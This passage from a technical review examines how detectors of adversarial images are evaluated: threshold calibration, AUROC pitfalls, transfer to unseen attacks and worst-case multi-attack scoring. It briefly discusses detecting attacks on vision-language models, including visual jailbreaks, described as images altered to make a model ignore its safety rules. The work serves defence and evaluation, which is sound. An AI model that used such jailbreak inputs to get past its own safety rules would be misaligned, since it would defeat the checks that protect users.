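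One remedy is to take a majority vote over several frames, as driving software often does. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, 2023) studies this idea for a detector, using videos of clean and physically attacked traffic signs. Suppose the software divides the video into groups of five frames and raises an alarm if the detector flags at least three frames in a group. If the detector's errors were independent, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% on single frames would become 99.9% and 0.12% on groups, which would mean about 17 false alarms an hour.

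However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so glare that raises the score of one will probably raise the score of the next. If every error affected all five frames in a group, the vote would still be wrong for 5% of groups, or 720 an hour. Each mistake would be counted once instead of five times, but the detector would be no better at telling clean video from attacked video.

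Some evidence suggests that extra frames can add little. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor that warns when a car's laser-scan (LiDAR) object detector has missed an object. Using four scans over 1.5 seconds instead of one raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered its FPR at 95% TPR from 82% to 76%. If the scores followed a bell curve and the object stayed missed throughout, averaging four independent scans would have raised the AUROC to about 0.83. The monitor looks for missed objects rather than attacks, but a detector of attacked images would face the same overlap between neighbouring frames.

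The effects of an attack can persist too. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), attacks on three driving models caused failures that lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average. The study concludes that requiring agreement across three to five frames would not protect the models, because the outputs would be consistently wrong. A detector that misses an attack in one frame may also keep missing it.

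AUROC ignores the order of the frames, so it can't show whether false alarms are clustered or scattered. A hundred false alarms in a row might interrupt a drive once, while a hundred scattered ones could interrupt it a hundred times, but the AUROC is the same in both cases if the scores are the same. *From Frames to Events* (2026), which deals with unusual human behaviour in video, therefore recommends scoring whole events instead of single frames.

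### A high AUROC with a poor threshold

AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks images, so it can be close to 1 even if the chosen threshold is useless. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) attached a small detector network to one layer of an image classifier and trained it on FGSM attacks. They then tested it on a set of images in which half were clean and half had been altered by a weak PGD attack. Its AUROC was 0.999, but its accuracy was only 50.4%, about what it would have scored by calling every image clean.

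The detector output a probability, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 was far too high for this attack. About 99% of the clean images scored below 0.001, while over 99% of the attacked images it missed at 0.5 scored above 0.001. With a cut-off of 0.001, its accuracy would have been over 99%.

Sterneck and colleagues found this threshold by examining the test scores, a practice that Arp and colleagues warn against. But the builder could have found nearly the same threshold without seeing any PGD images. About 99% of clean images scored below 0.001, so setting the threshold for an FPR of 1% on separate clean images would have put it close to that value.

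In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared sets of images for choosing the thresholds of runtime monitors, which watch a model in operation and reject outputs they classify as unsafe. They counted a rejection as correct if the model's answer was wrong, whether or not anyone had attacked the image. They combined three image collections, two networks and four scoring methods into 24 monitors and tested each on nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar classes, three image changes (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool).

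For each test, they set the threshold on four different collections of images:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat used in the test
- ordinary images and the other eight threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

They also compared two targets for choosing the threshold, which brought the total to 1,728 results. One was F1, which combines precision and recall, calculated after balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. The other was the g-mean, the square root of the product of the TPR and the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. In 116 of 864 experiments, using F1 without balancing had produced a monitor that rejected every image.

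Knowing the tested threat in advance gave the best thresholds, but knowing only the other eight threats did not reliably help. Adding those eight to the ordinary images improved the results when the target was F1 and worsened them when it was the g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each approach, ordinary images alone gave a higher g-mean, and F1 did not differ significantly. They therefore recommend using only ordinary images if the threat is unknown. The eight other threats always included blurred images and unfamiliar classes as well as attacks, so they did not test whether knowing some attacks helps with other attacks.

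The images used to choose a threshold can change how many errors a monitor catches. In one example from Dang and colleagues, a monitor tested on FGSM images had an AUROC of 0.848 whichever threshold it used. With the g-mean threshold chosen on ordinary images, it caught 91% of the model's wrong answers and rejected 32% of the correct ones. Adding the other eight threats when choosing the threshold lowered those figures to 61% and 16%. Dang and colleagues picked this example because its results varied the most, so the differences are usually smaller.

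The g-mean is a questionable target when attacks are rare, because it gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting correct answers. In this example, even when the tested threat was included in choosing the threshold, the detector rejected 29% of correct answers. On a camera running at 20 frames a second, that would be about 20,000 rejected frames an hour.

### Setting the threshold on clean images

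Several recent detectors use thresholds set on clean images alone, which requires no guess about the attack. Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean calibration images from lowest to highest and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the target FPR. With 100 images and a target of 5%, that is the 96th score. If new clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, the chance of flagging one is at most 5%.

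That guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and a single small set can give an FPR far from the target. When Yun and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 CIFAR-10 images for calibration, the FPR on other images averaged 5.25%, but it was above 8.3% in 5% of the draws. With 2,500 images, it stayed below 5.8% in 95% of the draws.

Wan and Yang set the threshold high enough that the true false positive rate (FPR) exceeds the target in at most 5% of calibration draws. With their 50,000 calibration images and 0.1% target, a simple percentile would leave 50 images above the threshold, but their stricter rule leaves about 38. The rule requires at least 2,995 clean images for a 0.1% target and 149 for a 2% target, so the 100 images that *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* used for a 2% target would be too few.

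Neither rule protects against a change in the clean images. Yun and colleagues set a threshold that gave an FPR of 5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to images that had been altered but not attacked. The FPR stayed near 5% after mild changes in brightness or contrast, but rose to 35% with added noise and 79% with heavy pixelation. Choosing a new threshold for each kind of image brought all the rates back to about 5%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same concern about detectors of prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules, because collections of harmless prompts can differ from what real users type.

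A builder can prepare for such changes by including them in the calibration. *USAD* (2026), whose detector judges batches of images rather than single ones, set thresholds that flagged only 1%, 3% or 5% of clean batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection similar to CIFAR-10. But this calibration covers only the changes the builder thought to include.

A new threshold can also miss many of the attacks that the old one caught. Wan and Yang set thresholds on ImageNet photographs for a target false-positive rate of 0.5% and applied them to satellite images. One older method, GeoLID, caught 84% of successful attacks but flagged 57% of clean images. After recalibration on 3,000 clean satellite images, it flagged 0.2% of clean images but caught 29% of attacks. Wan and Yang's own detector caught every attack and flagged none of 2,000 clean satellite images with either threshold.

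A new threshold helps only if the detector still scores attacked images higher than clean ones. The sparse-autoencoder study found that scores sometimes just shifted up or down on new kinds of images. Upward shifts caused false alarms and downward shifts caused missed attacks, and moving the threshold could reduce either problem. But with a different attack, the scores of clean and attacked images could overlap so much that no threshold separated them.

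## Experiments with known and unseen attacks

A detector's attack-dependence is how much its measured performance changes with the attacks that its designers and testers use. Attacks can influence the result in three ways. A detector trained on attacked images learns the marks of the attacks that produced them. Designers who use attacked images to choose a threshold or other settings get settings that suit those attacks. The final score also depends on which attacks are in the test set, even for a detector that has never trained on an attacked image.

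An attack is unseen only if nobody used it to train or tune the detector. Papers often check the training and forget the tuning.

### Tuning and the choice of test attacks

The same detector can score very differently depending on how it is tuned. Krakover and colleagues compared their CLIP detector with an older one by Lee and colleagues, which measures how far the target model's internal activity on an image lies from its usual activity on clean images. They tested two versions of the older detector, one tuned separately for each attack and a general one that assumed no knowledge of the attack. With a ResNet34 network as the target model, the AUROC on PGD images was 91.5% for the separately tuned version and 13.1% for the general one. The average over seven attacks fell from 78.9% to 38.9%. On three other target models, the average fell by only 5 to 10 points. The two versions have identical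 scores on FGSM, which suggests that Krakover and colleagues tuned the general version on FGSM images.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, also tuned the older detectors in their comparison separately for each attack. One of these detectors compares an image with its nearest neighbours among other images. On CIFAR-100, they set it to use 10 neighbours for PGD and 90 for a weak version of AutoAttack. A detector in use needs a single setting for all images, so it will probably score lower than in these tests.

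A detector fitted only to clean images can still depend on attacks if attacked images influence the choice of threshold. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, run each image through the target model and a compressed copy of the image through a second network, then measure how much the two results differ. They report catching 97% to 100% of attacked images across seven attacks and three image collections. But they chose the threshold so that all the clean images fell below it and it would "still give good results on the adversarial data". Their results therefore can't show whether clean images alone would have led to much the same threshold.

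A detector that learns and sets its threshold from clean images alone avoids both problems, but its test score still depends on which attacks the test includes. Such a detector measures some property of an image and flags unusual values. It misses any attack that leaves that property nearly unchanged, however well it has learned what clean images look like.

The CLIP detector, whose scoring rule is fitted to clean images alone, shows how large this effect can be. These are its AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet, in percent, for four target models:

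| Target model | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Square | CW | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 93.6 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 92.5 |
| ResNet34 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 93.3 |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 92.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 85.0 |

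On DeiT-Small, the same detector would have averaged 98.3% in a test with only the first five attacks and 78.0% in a test with only CW and DeepFool.

Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the perturbations. CLIP reacts to noise, and CW and DeepFool make changes that follow the edges already in the image, while the other attacks make changes that look more like noise. They found that the edges of the perturbation correlated more strongly with the edges of the image for CW and DeepFool. However, these two attacks also make much smaller changes than an attack with a budget of 8/255. Krakover and colleagues found that the shift in CLIP's output grows with the budget, so the size of the changes could explain part or all of the gap.

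Krakover and colleagues used attacks to choose both the CLIP detector's captions and its method of combining the ten similarities. They picked the captions by hand according to how well they worked on validation images. "An image with noise" made the final list, while "A noisy image" was almost useless against every attack. The validation scores for the chosen combining method match the test scores on DeiT-Small to two decimals for all seven attacks, so the two sets of images may well have been the same. The choice of combining method probably had little effect, since two of the three alternatives had averages within 1.5 points of the chosen method's.

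### Retests with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 how much a detector's test results can depend on the strength of the attack. They retested ten detectors, first with an attacker who did not know about the detector and used CW against the target model alone.

Two of the detectors were simple classifiers trained on clean and attacked images. Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for attacked images to the target model, while Gong and colleagues trained a separate network. In Carlini and Wagner's versions, both caught nearly all the images made with FGSM and with JSMA, an older attack that changes selected pixels. After training on CW images, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new CW images on MNIST, respectively. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the CW images meant flagging 40% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, their accuracy would be 65%, compared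 with 50% for guessing.

The CW attack produced both the training and the test images, so the detectors failed on an attack they had trained on. This result doesn't show that detectors fail on unseen attacks, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. Carlini and Wagner found that these detectors could even generalize a little on MNIST, where training on untargeted CW images was enough to catch targeted ones.

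Other detectors also did worse against CW. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10. On CW images, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. They found this detector very hard to train, so someone else might have done better. Li and Li's detector originally caught 80% of ImageNet photographs altered by an early attack, with no false alarms. Trained and tested on CW images, its first stage caught 62% on MNIST with an FPR of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with an FPR of 40%. The change of dataset may account for some of that drop.

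Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector still caught most images from the stronger attack, CW. It runs the target model many times with random parts switched off and flags images on which the outputs vary. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images, with an FPR below 1%. It caught 75% of CW images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so a detector does not always do worse on the harder image collection.

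The retests also included detectors fitted to clean images. One, also by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how typical an image is by comparing the activity it produces in the target model's last hidden layer with that produced by clean training images. The detector is meant to rate attacked images as less typical, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of the CW images as more typical than the clean photographs they were made from. It was fitted without attacked images, so overfitting to them can't explain this result.

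Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, breaks each image down into components and looks for unusual values in those that contribute little to clean images. It worked on MNIST because these components mostly describe the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits and slightly above zero after an attack. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

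Carlini and Wagner tried to break the detectors rather than rank them. Five years later, Aldahdooh and colleagues published a common benchmark that tested eight detectors on four image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs). The benchmark included attacks with full, partial and no access to the target model. Aldahdooh and colleagues also released the code so that other researchers could add detectors. The retest of the natural-scene-statistics detector came from this benchmark.

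A shared benchmark makes detectors easier to compare because they are all tested on the same images and attack settings. But every score still depends on the benchmark's list of attacks. Once that list is public, designers can tune their detectors to it, perhaps unintentionally, by keeping whichever version scores best.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

The most direct way to measure how much a detector depends on its training data is to train one version on each attack and test every version on every attack. The results form a matrix with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. The diagonal holds the results for known attacks.

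Wang and colleagues published unusually complete matrices of this kind. Their detector converts the activity of five layers of the target model into five lists of numbers of equal length. A small network designed to judge whether a text is positive or negative then classifies the lists as if they were the words of a sentence. The idea is that an attack's effect builds up from layer to layer, as a mood builds up over a sentence. They used 11 attack settings, three image collections and two target models, giving six matrices with 726 results in all.

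The table shows part of the matrix for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 as the target model, with AUROCs in percent. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack have a budget of 8/255. EAD is a variant of CW that also keeps the L1 size of the change small.

| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 60.2 |
| PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
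| AutoAttack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepFool | 99.1 | 91.7 | 34.8 | 94.5 | 91.7 |
| EAD | 99.4 | 94.8 | 48.0 | 92.5 | 94.4 |

The diagonal shows whether an attack leaves a trace that this kind of detector can learn to recognise. A low value there, like Carlini and Wagner's result for CW on CIFAR-10, means that more varied training data would probably not help much. If the diagonal is high but another value in the same column is low, the attack leaves a detectable trace, but the detector in that row learned a different one. For example, a detector trained on AutoAttack images separates them perfectly from clean ones, but one trained on DeepFool images has an AUROC of only 34.8% on AutoAttack images.

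An AUROC below 50% is worse than guessing. At 34.8%, the detector rates the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in about two out of three pairs. Wang and colleagues mention that the AUROC falls below 50% when a detector trained on EAD is tested on AutoAttack, but their matrices contain 11 such results, all on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack as the test attack. The lowest is 26.7%, for a detector trained on FGSM with an Inception-V3 as the target model.

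Averaging AUROC over attacks hides these failures. The detector trained on DeepFool averages 85.6% in the full CIFAR-100 matrix, which includes its 94.5% on DeepFool itself as well as the 34.8%. The 11 attack settings also come from seven algorithms, four of which appear twice with different settings, so an average over a row can count nearly identical attacks as separate successes. For example, a detector trained on AutoAttack with one budget gets credit for detecting AutoAttack with another.

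The attacks in the table fall into two groups. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack work within an L-infinity budget, while DeepFool and EAD look for a small change just large enough to succeed. Detectors trained on any attack in one group did well on the others in that group. Detectors trained on the L-infinity attacks did poorly on both small-change attacks, but those trained on the small-change attacks did well on FGSM and PGD and failed only on AutoAttack.

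CW moved between these groups depending on the network, so a designer cannot rely on training with one attack from each group. With the ResNet-34, a detector trained on CW had an AUROC of 99.4% on AutoAttack and 65.9% on DeepFool, compared with 29.8% and 83.4% with the Inception-V3. CW's settings were the same with both networks, so the attack's name and settings are not enough to predict what a detector will learn from it.

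The attack budget used in training also affects detection. Lowering the PGD budget from 8/255 (about 0.031) to 0.02 raised the AUROC from 71.7% to 88.4% on DeepFool and from 63.8% to 84.1% on EAD, presumably because the smaller changes to the images were closer to those DeepFool and EAD make.

The image collection can matter even more. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-34, the detector trained on DeepFool scored at least 96.1% on every attack. Its score on the AutoAttack setting was 99.9%, compared with 34.8% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the target model, which classified 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 75% of clean CIFAR-100 images. They argue that its internal activity is therefore less informative on CIFAR-100. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same activity was enough for perfect detection when the detector was trained on AutoAttack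 images.

For tasks with many classes, Wang and colleagues recommend combining a detector trained on DeepFool with one trained on PGD. This is sensible given the matrix, but they chose the pair after seeing the results for all the attacks, so testing the combination on unseen attacks would require new ones.

### What carries over to a new attack

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, built a detector that does not use the target model. It computes 51 numbers from the image, most of them describing fine patterns and the strength and direction of brightness changes, and passes them to a small standard classifier. They tried a support-vector machine (SVM), a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

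They tested the detector on FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet photographs. On known attacks, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9%. For unseen attacks, they report 16 transfer settings, with accuracy between 86.2% and 99.6%. Only 12 of these settings train the detector on one attack and test it on a different one. The other four use a test set that mixes all four attacks, including the one used in training.

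The lowest accuracy came from the neural network version trained on CW:

| Test attack | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| DAmageNet | 86.2% | 99.2% |

The detector still ranked almost all DAmageNet images above the clean ones, but the threshold set in training no longer separated the two groups. If all the errors were of one kind, 86.2% accuracy on a balanced test would mean that the detector missed about 28% of the attacked images or flagged about 28% of the clean ones. Sterneck and colleagues' detector had failed in the same way on weak PGD images.

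Which version looks best depends on whether the measure is AUROC, which assesses ranking, or accuracy, which depends on a threshold. Yang and colleagues recommend XGBoost, which had the highest average AUROC, but the SVM had a higher average accuracy in the transfer settings (96.9% compared with 95.2%).

FeatureLens lost less accuracy on new attacks than an older detector based on which units of the target model are active. The older detector's accuracy was 98% to 99% on known attacks but averaged 84% to 86% in the transfer settings. This fits the idea that a detector tied to one model's internal activity adapts more closely to the attacks in its training set, though one comparison is weak evidence for a general rule.

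*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* chose the attack-related features using SSA-CWA, an older attack on vision-language models, then tested the detector on two newer, stronger attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The results depended on which part of the model the detector examined. The table gives the percentage of attacked images caught, with M-Attack first and FOA-Attack second.

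| Layers examined | NIPS17 photographs | LLaVA photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vision layer | 91 / 90 | 98 / 98 | 83 / 83 |
| Layer that passes image data to the language model | 35 / 37 | 58 / 56 | 30 / 28 |
| Three layers combined | 99 / 98 | 99 / 98 | 90 / 91 |

The later layer on its own caught 79% to 95% of images from the two newer attacks when it used features chosen for those attacks, so its drop to between 28% and 58% comes from the change of attack. The study suggests that attacks differ in how they distort an image's overall content but disturb its fine texture similarly, and the first vision layer responds mainly to texture.

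Combining layers probably contributed more to the combined version's recovery than the sparse autoencoder did. The study's simpler detector, which uses average responses to clean and attacked images, caught only 3% to 4% of the newer attacks on the NIPS17 photographs when it used one layer, but caught all of them when it used three.

### How different the unseen attacks are

Good results on unseen attacks mean less if those attacks closely resemble the training attack or each other. The sparse-autoencoder study found that its two test attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, activate almost the same attack-related features, so using both is closer to running one test twice. Although the detector learned its features from SSA-CWA alone, FOA-Attack wasn't fully unseen either. Preliminary experiments had used it to compare nine places in the model, and the combined detector uses the three layers that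 did best.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested a wider range of attacks. Their detector protects a CLIP-style model by comparing each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarises the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network classifies these numbers. They trained it on PGD images and tested it on four other attacks, using three image collections and three versions of the target model.

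The table gives the average AUROC in percent over the nine combinations, and the last column gives the range for training on PGD. MI-FGSM repeats the FGSM step with added momentum, and Flow moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 92.2–99.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 92.4–99.5 |
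| CW | 98.1 | 94.5 | 90.4–98.7 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 90.1–96.6 |

Performance fell least on the attacks most like PGD. MI-FGSM had the same budget, step size and number of steps as the PGD attack used in training, and two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative fallback, which was probably even more like PGD. CW has a different objective and no fixed budget. Flow alters the image in an entirely different way, and the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.4% when the detector trained on Flow to 7.2% when it trained on PGD. The results for CW and Flow are therefore better evidence about new attacks than the average over all four.

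Even so, an AUROC above 90% on an attack that moves pixels around is a good result for a detector trained only on brightness changes. It is less clear whether the detector needed to train on attacks at all. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a standard method for detecting OOD images, which uses only the target model's confidence in its top class and needs no training. Its AUROC ranged from 58.3% to nearly 100%, and it beat the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 comparisons, eight of them on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, the PGD-trained detector won every time, often by more than 20 points. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore reflect attacks that are easy to detect on a particular image collection.

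FeatureLens raises a similar question about what counts as new. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model ignore its safety rules, and describe these as an emerging attack. The detector was 86.8% accurate at a budget of 16/255 and 98.2% accurate with no limit on the change. But they say they split the jailbreak images into training and test sets, so the detector may already have learned from some of them. The smallest budget they tested was also twice the common 8/255.

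### Is there a shared trace of attack?

Researchers often take good transfer as a sign that attacks leave a common trace, which a detector could use to catch future attacks. Some results support this. FeatureLens with XGBoost had an average AUROC above 99% in its transfer settings, without access to the target model. In the sparse-autoencoder study, many features in the first vision layer responded to both older and newer attacks. A detector trained on PGD images also recognised most Flow images, even though the two attacks share little beyond their goal and their use of gradients.

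The CIFAR-100 matrix is the strongest evidence that attacks do not all leave the same trace. If they did, a detector trained on DeepFool images should not have ranked AutoAttack images as less suspicious than clean ones. The results fit better with the idea that groups of attacks share traces, and that these groups depend partly on the target model and the images.

The shared trace could also be ordinary noise or an effect of file processing, rather than something specific to attacks. Most common attacks add fine, noise-like detail, and several of these detectors detect such detail. The CLIP detector's captions describe noise and corrupted pixels, and the most important features in FeatureLens measure fine patterns and brightness changes. A noise detector would transfer well among noise-like attacks, do worse on CW and DeepFool, and wrongly flag grainy photographs. Detectors could also rely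 on differences in file processing, since DAmageNet comes from a different source than the other attacked images.

A test to separate these explanations would need to leave out a whole group of attacks, not just one algorithm, during both training and tuning. It would also need clean images with harmless noise of the same size as the attacks, saved in the same way as the attacked images. If a detector caught the left-out attacks and did not flag the noisy clean images, that would be good evidence that the attacks share a trace, at least when attackers don't try to evade the detector.

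## Tests that count the worst attack on each image

A table of a detector's scores on each attack doesn't show whether the attacks evade it on the same photographs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the images from each of two attacks. An attacker who can use either one gets past the detector on 10% of photographs if both attacks work on the same ones, and on 20% if no photograph works for both.

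*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes this problem for classifiers with an example of two images and two attacks. One attack fools the model only on the first image, and the other only on the second. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every image and keeps the better result succeeds every time. Goodfellow called this attack bundling and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks.

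AutoAttack also combines attacks, running its four in turn and moving on from an image once one of them fools the model. This gives the worst case for the classifier but not for a detector, because AutoAttack keeps the first version that fools the model. A detector that catches that version might miss one from a later attack.

### How MEAD scores a detector

Granese and colleagues applied the idea to detectors in MEAD, short for "multi-armed" evaluation of detectors. The tester attacks each clean image in several ways, discards the versions that do not fool the target model, and runs the detector on the rest. The detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every remaining version.

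In symbols, let f be the target model, y the correct class, and x'ₐ the version of clean image x that attack a produces. D is 1 if the detector flags an image and 0 if it does not. The successful attacks on x are

S(x) = {a : f(x'ₐ) ≠ y}

and the image counts as

- a true positive if D(x'ₐ) = 1 for every a in S(x)
- a false negative if D(x'ₐ) = 0 for at least one a in S(x)

If every attack on an image fails, S(x) is empty and there is nothing to detect, so the tester has to leave that image out of the attacked class. Clean images count as true negatives or false positives as usual, so adding attacks does not change the FPR.

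Suppose a tester runs five attacks on a photograph of a truck. Four fool the model, and the detector flags three of those four. An ordinary test would record three hits and one miss, but MEAD records a single false negative for the photograph because the detector missed one of the successful attacks.

The difference can be large over a whole dataset. If all five attacks succeed on every image and the detector catches each attack on 90% of the images, the worst-case TPR depends on how the misses overlap. It is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the misses are independent, 90% if they all fall on the same images, and 50% if no two fall on the same image. With 13 attacks and independent misses, it would be 25%.

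Random guessing can score well below 50% on MEAD's AUROC. A detector flags every attacked version of an image exactly when it flags the one with the lowest score, so the worst-case AUROC is the chance that this lowest score is higher than that of a random clean image. If a detector gives every image an independent random score, that chance is 1/(k + 1) for k attacked versions, or 50% with one attack, 20% with four and about 7% with 13. A detector whose score depends only on the photograph, not the attack, gets about 50% however many attacks there are.

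### Changing what the attack maximises

Most tests vary the attack algorithm. MEAD also varies the objective, the quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible. FGSM, BIM and PGD usually maximise cross-entropy, which rises as the model's score for the correct class falls. MEAD adds three other objectives. Writing p for the model's class scores on the clean image and p' for its scores on the attacked one, the four are:

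- cross-entropy (ACE): −log p'(y)
- Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL): Σ p log(p / p')
- Fisher-Rao distance (FR): 2 arccos(Σ √(p p'))
- Gini impurity: 1 − √(Σ p'²)

KL and FR measure how far the model's scores have moved from those on the clean image. Gini measures only how evenly the model spreads its scores, without using the clean image or the correct class.

Suppose a model gives a clean photograph of a truck scores of 0.90 for truck, 0.05 for ship and 0.05 for frog. An attack could make the model misclassify it as a ship either confidently, with scores of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, or narrowly, with scores of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34.

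| Objective | Confidently wrong | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| KL | 3.32 | 0.79 |
| FR | 2.35 | 1.34 |
| Gini | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Three of the objectives push the classifier towards a confident mistake, while Gini pushes it towards an unsure one. A detector that has learned to recognise confident mistakes may therefore miss images made with Gini, even if the algorithm, norm and budget are the same.

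In a toy experiment by Granese and colleagues, changing the attack objective reduced detection accuracy from 71% to 62% in one comparison and from 87% to 63% in another.

### Results for five detectors

The main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test five existing detectors, including feature squeezing and the natural-scene-statistics detector (NSS). The attacks included FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW, DeepFool, Square Attack and one that slightly rotates and shifts the image. None of the attacks targeted the detectors.

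On CIFAR-10, the detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 53.0% to 71.8%. For L1-norm attacks, feature squeezing fell from about 93% on a single attack to 75% under the worst-case rule. NSS had the best overall results, though it did poorly in Aldahdooh and colleagues' retest.

Some detectors scored higher under the worst-case rule than on a single attack, even though catching every attacked version of an image can't be easier than catching one. Granese and colleagues attribute this to the discarded images, which caused the two scores to cover different sets of photographs.

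Suppose attack A fools the model on 200 of 1,000 photographs, and the detector catches 120 of those, or 60%. Attack B fools the model on all 1,000, and the detector catches every one. Under the worst-case rule, the detector fails only on the 80 photographs where it missed attack A, so it scores 92%. This is higher than its score on attack A alone because it includes the 800 photographs where attack A failed and the detector caught attack B. Calculating both scores on only the 200 photographs where A and B both succeeded would make them equal, at 60%.

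### Which attacks go into the group

On a fixed set of images, adding an attack can lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A tester could therefore make any detector look worse by adding attacks, or better by leaving some out. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, published enough detail to show how much this matters. They tested NSS on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, changing only the objectives in the group:

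| Objectives | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, KL | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| ACE, Gini | 88.7% | 43.6% |
| ACE, KL, FR | 90.1% | 37.6% |
| ACE, KL, FR, Gini | 87.3% | 46.7% |

The pair of objectives that included Gini gave a lower score than the group of three without it, so the choice of objectives mattered more than their number. At four times the budget, NSS caught nearly all the images and scored at least 99.6% with every combination.

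The choice of algorithm can matter far more. The 2024 paper follows MEAD's design, with 134 attacked datasets made from each clean one and sorted into 24 groups by norm and budget. The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for some of the groups. FGSM, BIM and PGD each appear with all four objectives. The last column shows results for a new detector that combines four simpler ones.

| Attacks on each image | Norm and budget | Number of attacks | NSS | Combined detector |
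|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L1, 5 | 4 | 48.5% | 62.1% |
| PGD | L1, 40 | 4 | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| DeepFool | L2, no budget | 1 | 57.0% | 81.6% |
| CW | L2, 0.01 | 1 | 56.4% | 53.4% |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | L-infinity, 0.031 | 12 | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | L-infinity, 0.0625 | 12 | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD, Square | L-infinity, 0.125 | 13 | 9.4% | 88.9% |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | L-infinity, 0.25 | 12 | 97.3% | 95.9% |

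NSS scored 97.3% against 12 attacks and 57.0% against DeepFool alone, but only 9.4% on the group with a budget of about 32/255. Square Attack is almost certainly the cause, because NSS scored at least 96% on the groups with half and twice that budget, which have the same attacks without Square Attack. If NSS gives the other 12 versions of an image much higher suspicion scores than clean images, the Square version nearly always has the lowest score, and most Square versions must score below clean images. At this budget, a person could probably see the stripes and squares that NSS missed.

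The "worst case" here also covers only the attacks within a single group. DeepFool and CW are each alone in their group, so their results are ordinary single-attack scores. In these tests, a detector never has to catch both DeepFool and PGD on the same photograph, although an attacker could choose either one.

The paper also reports results for NSS on SVHN, but some of them can't be right. In one group, a version of NSS has an AUROC of 3.0% and an FPR of 0.1% at 95% TPR. A detector with that FPR would have an AUROC of at least 94.9%.

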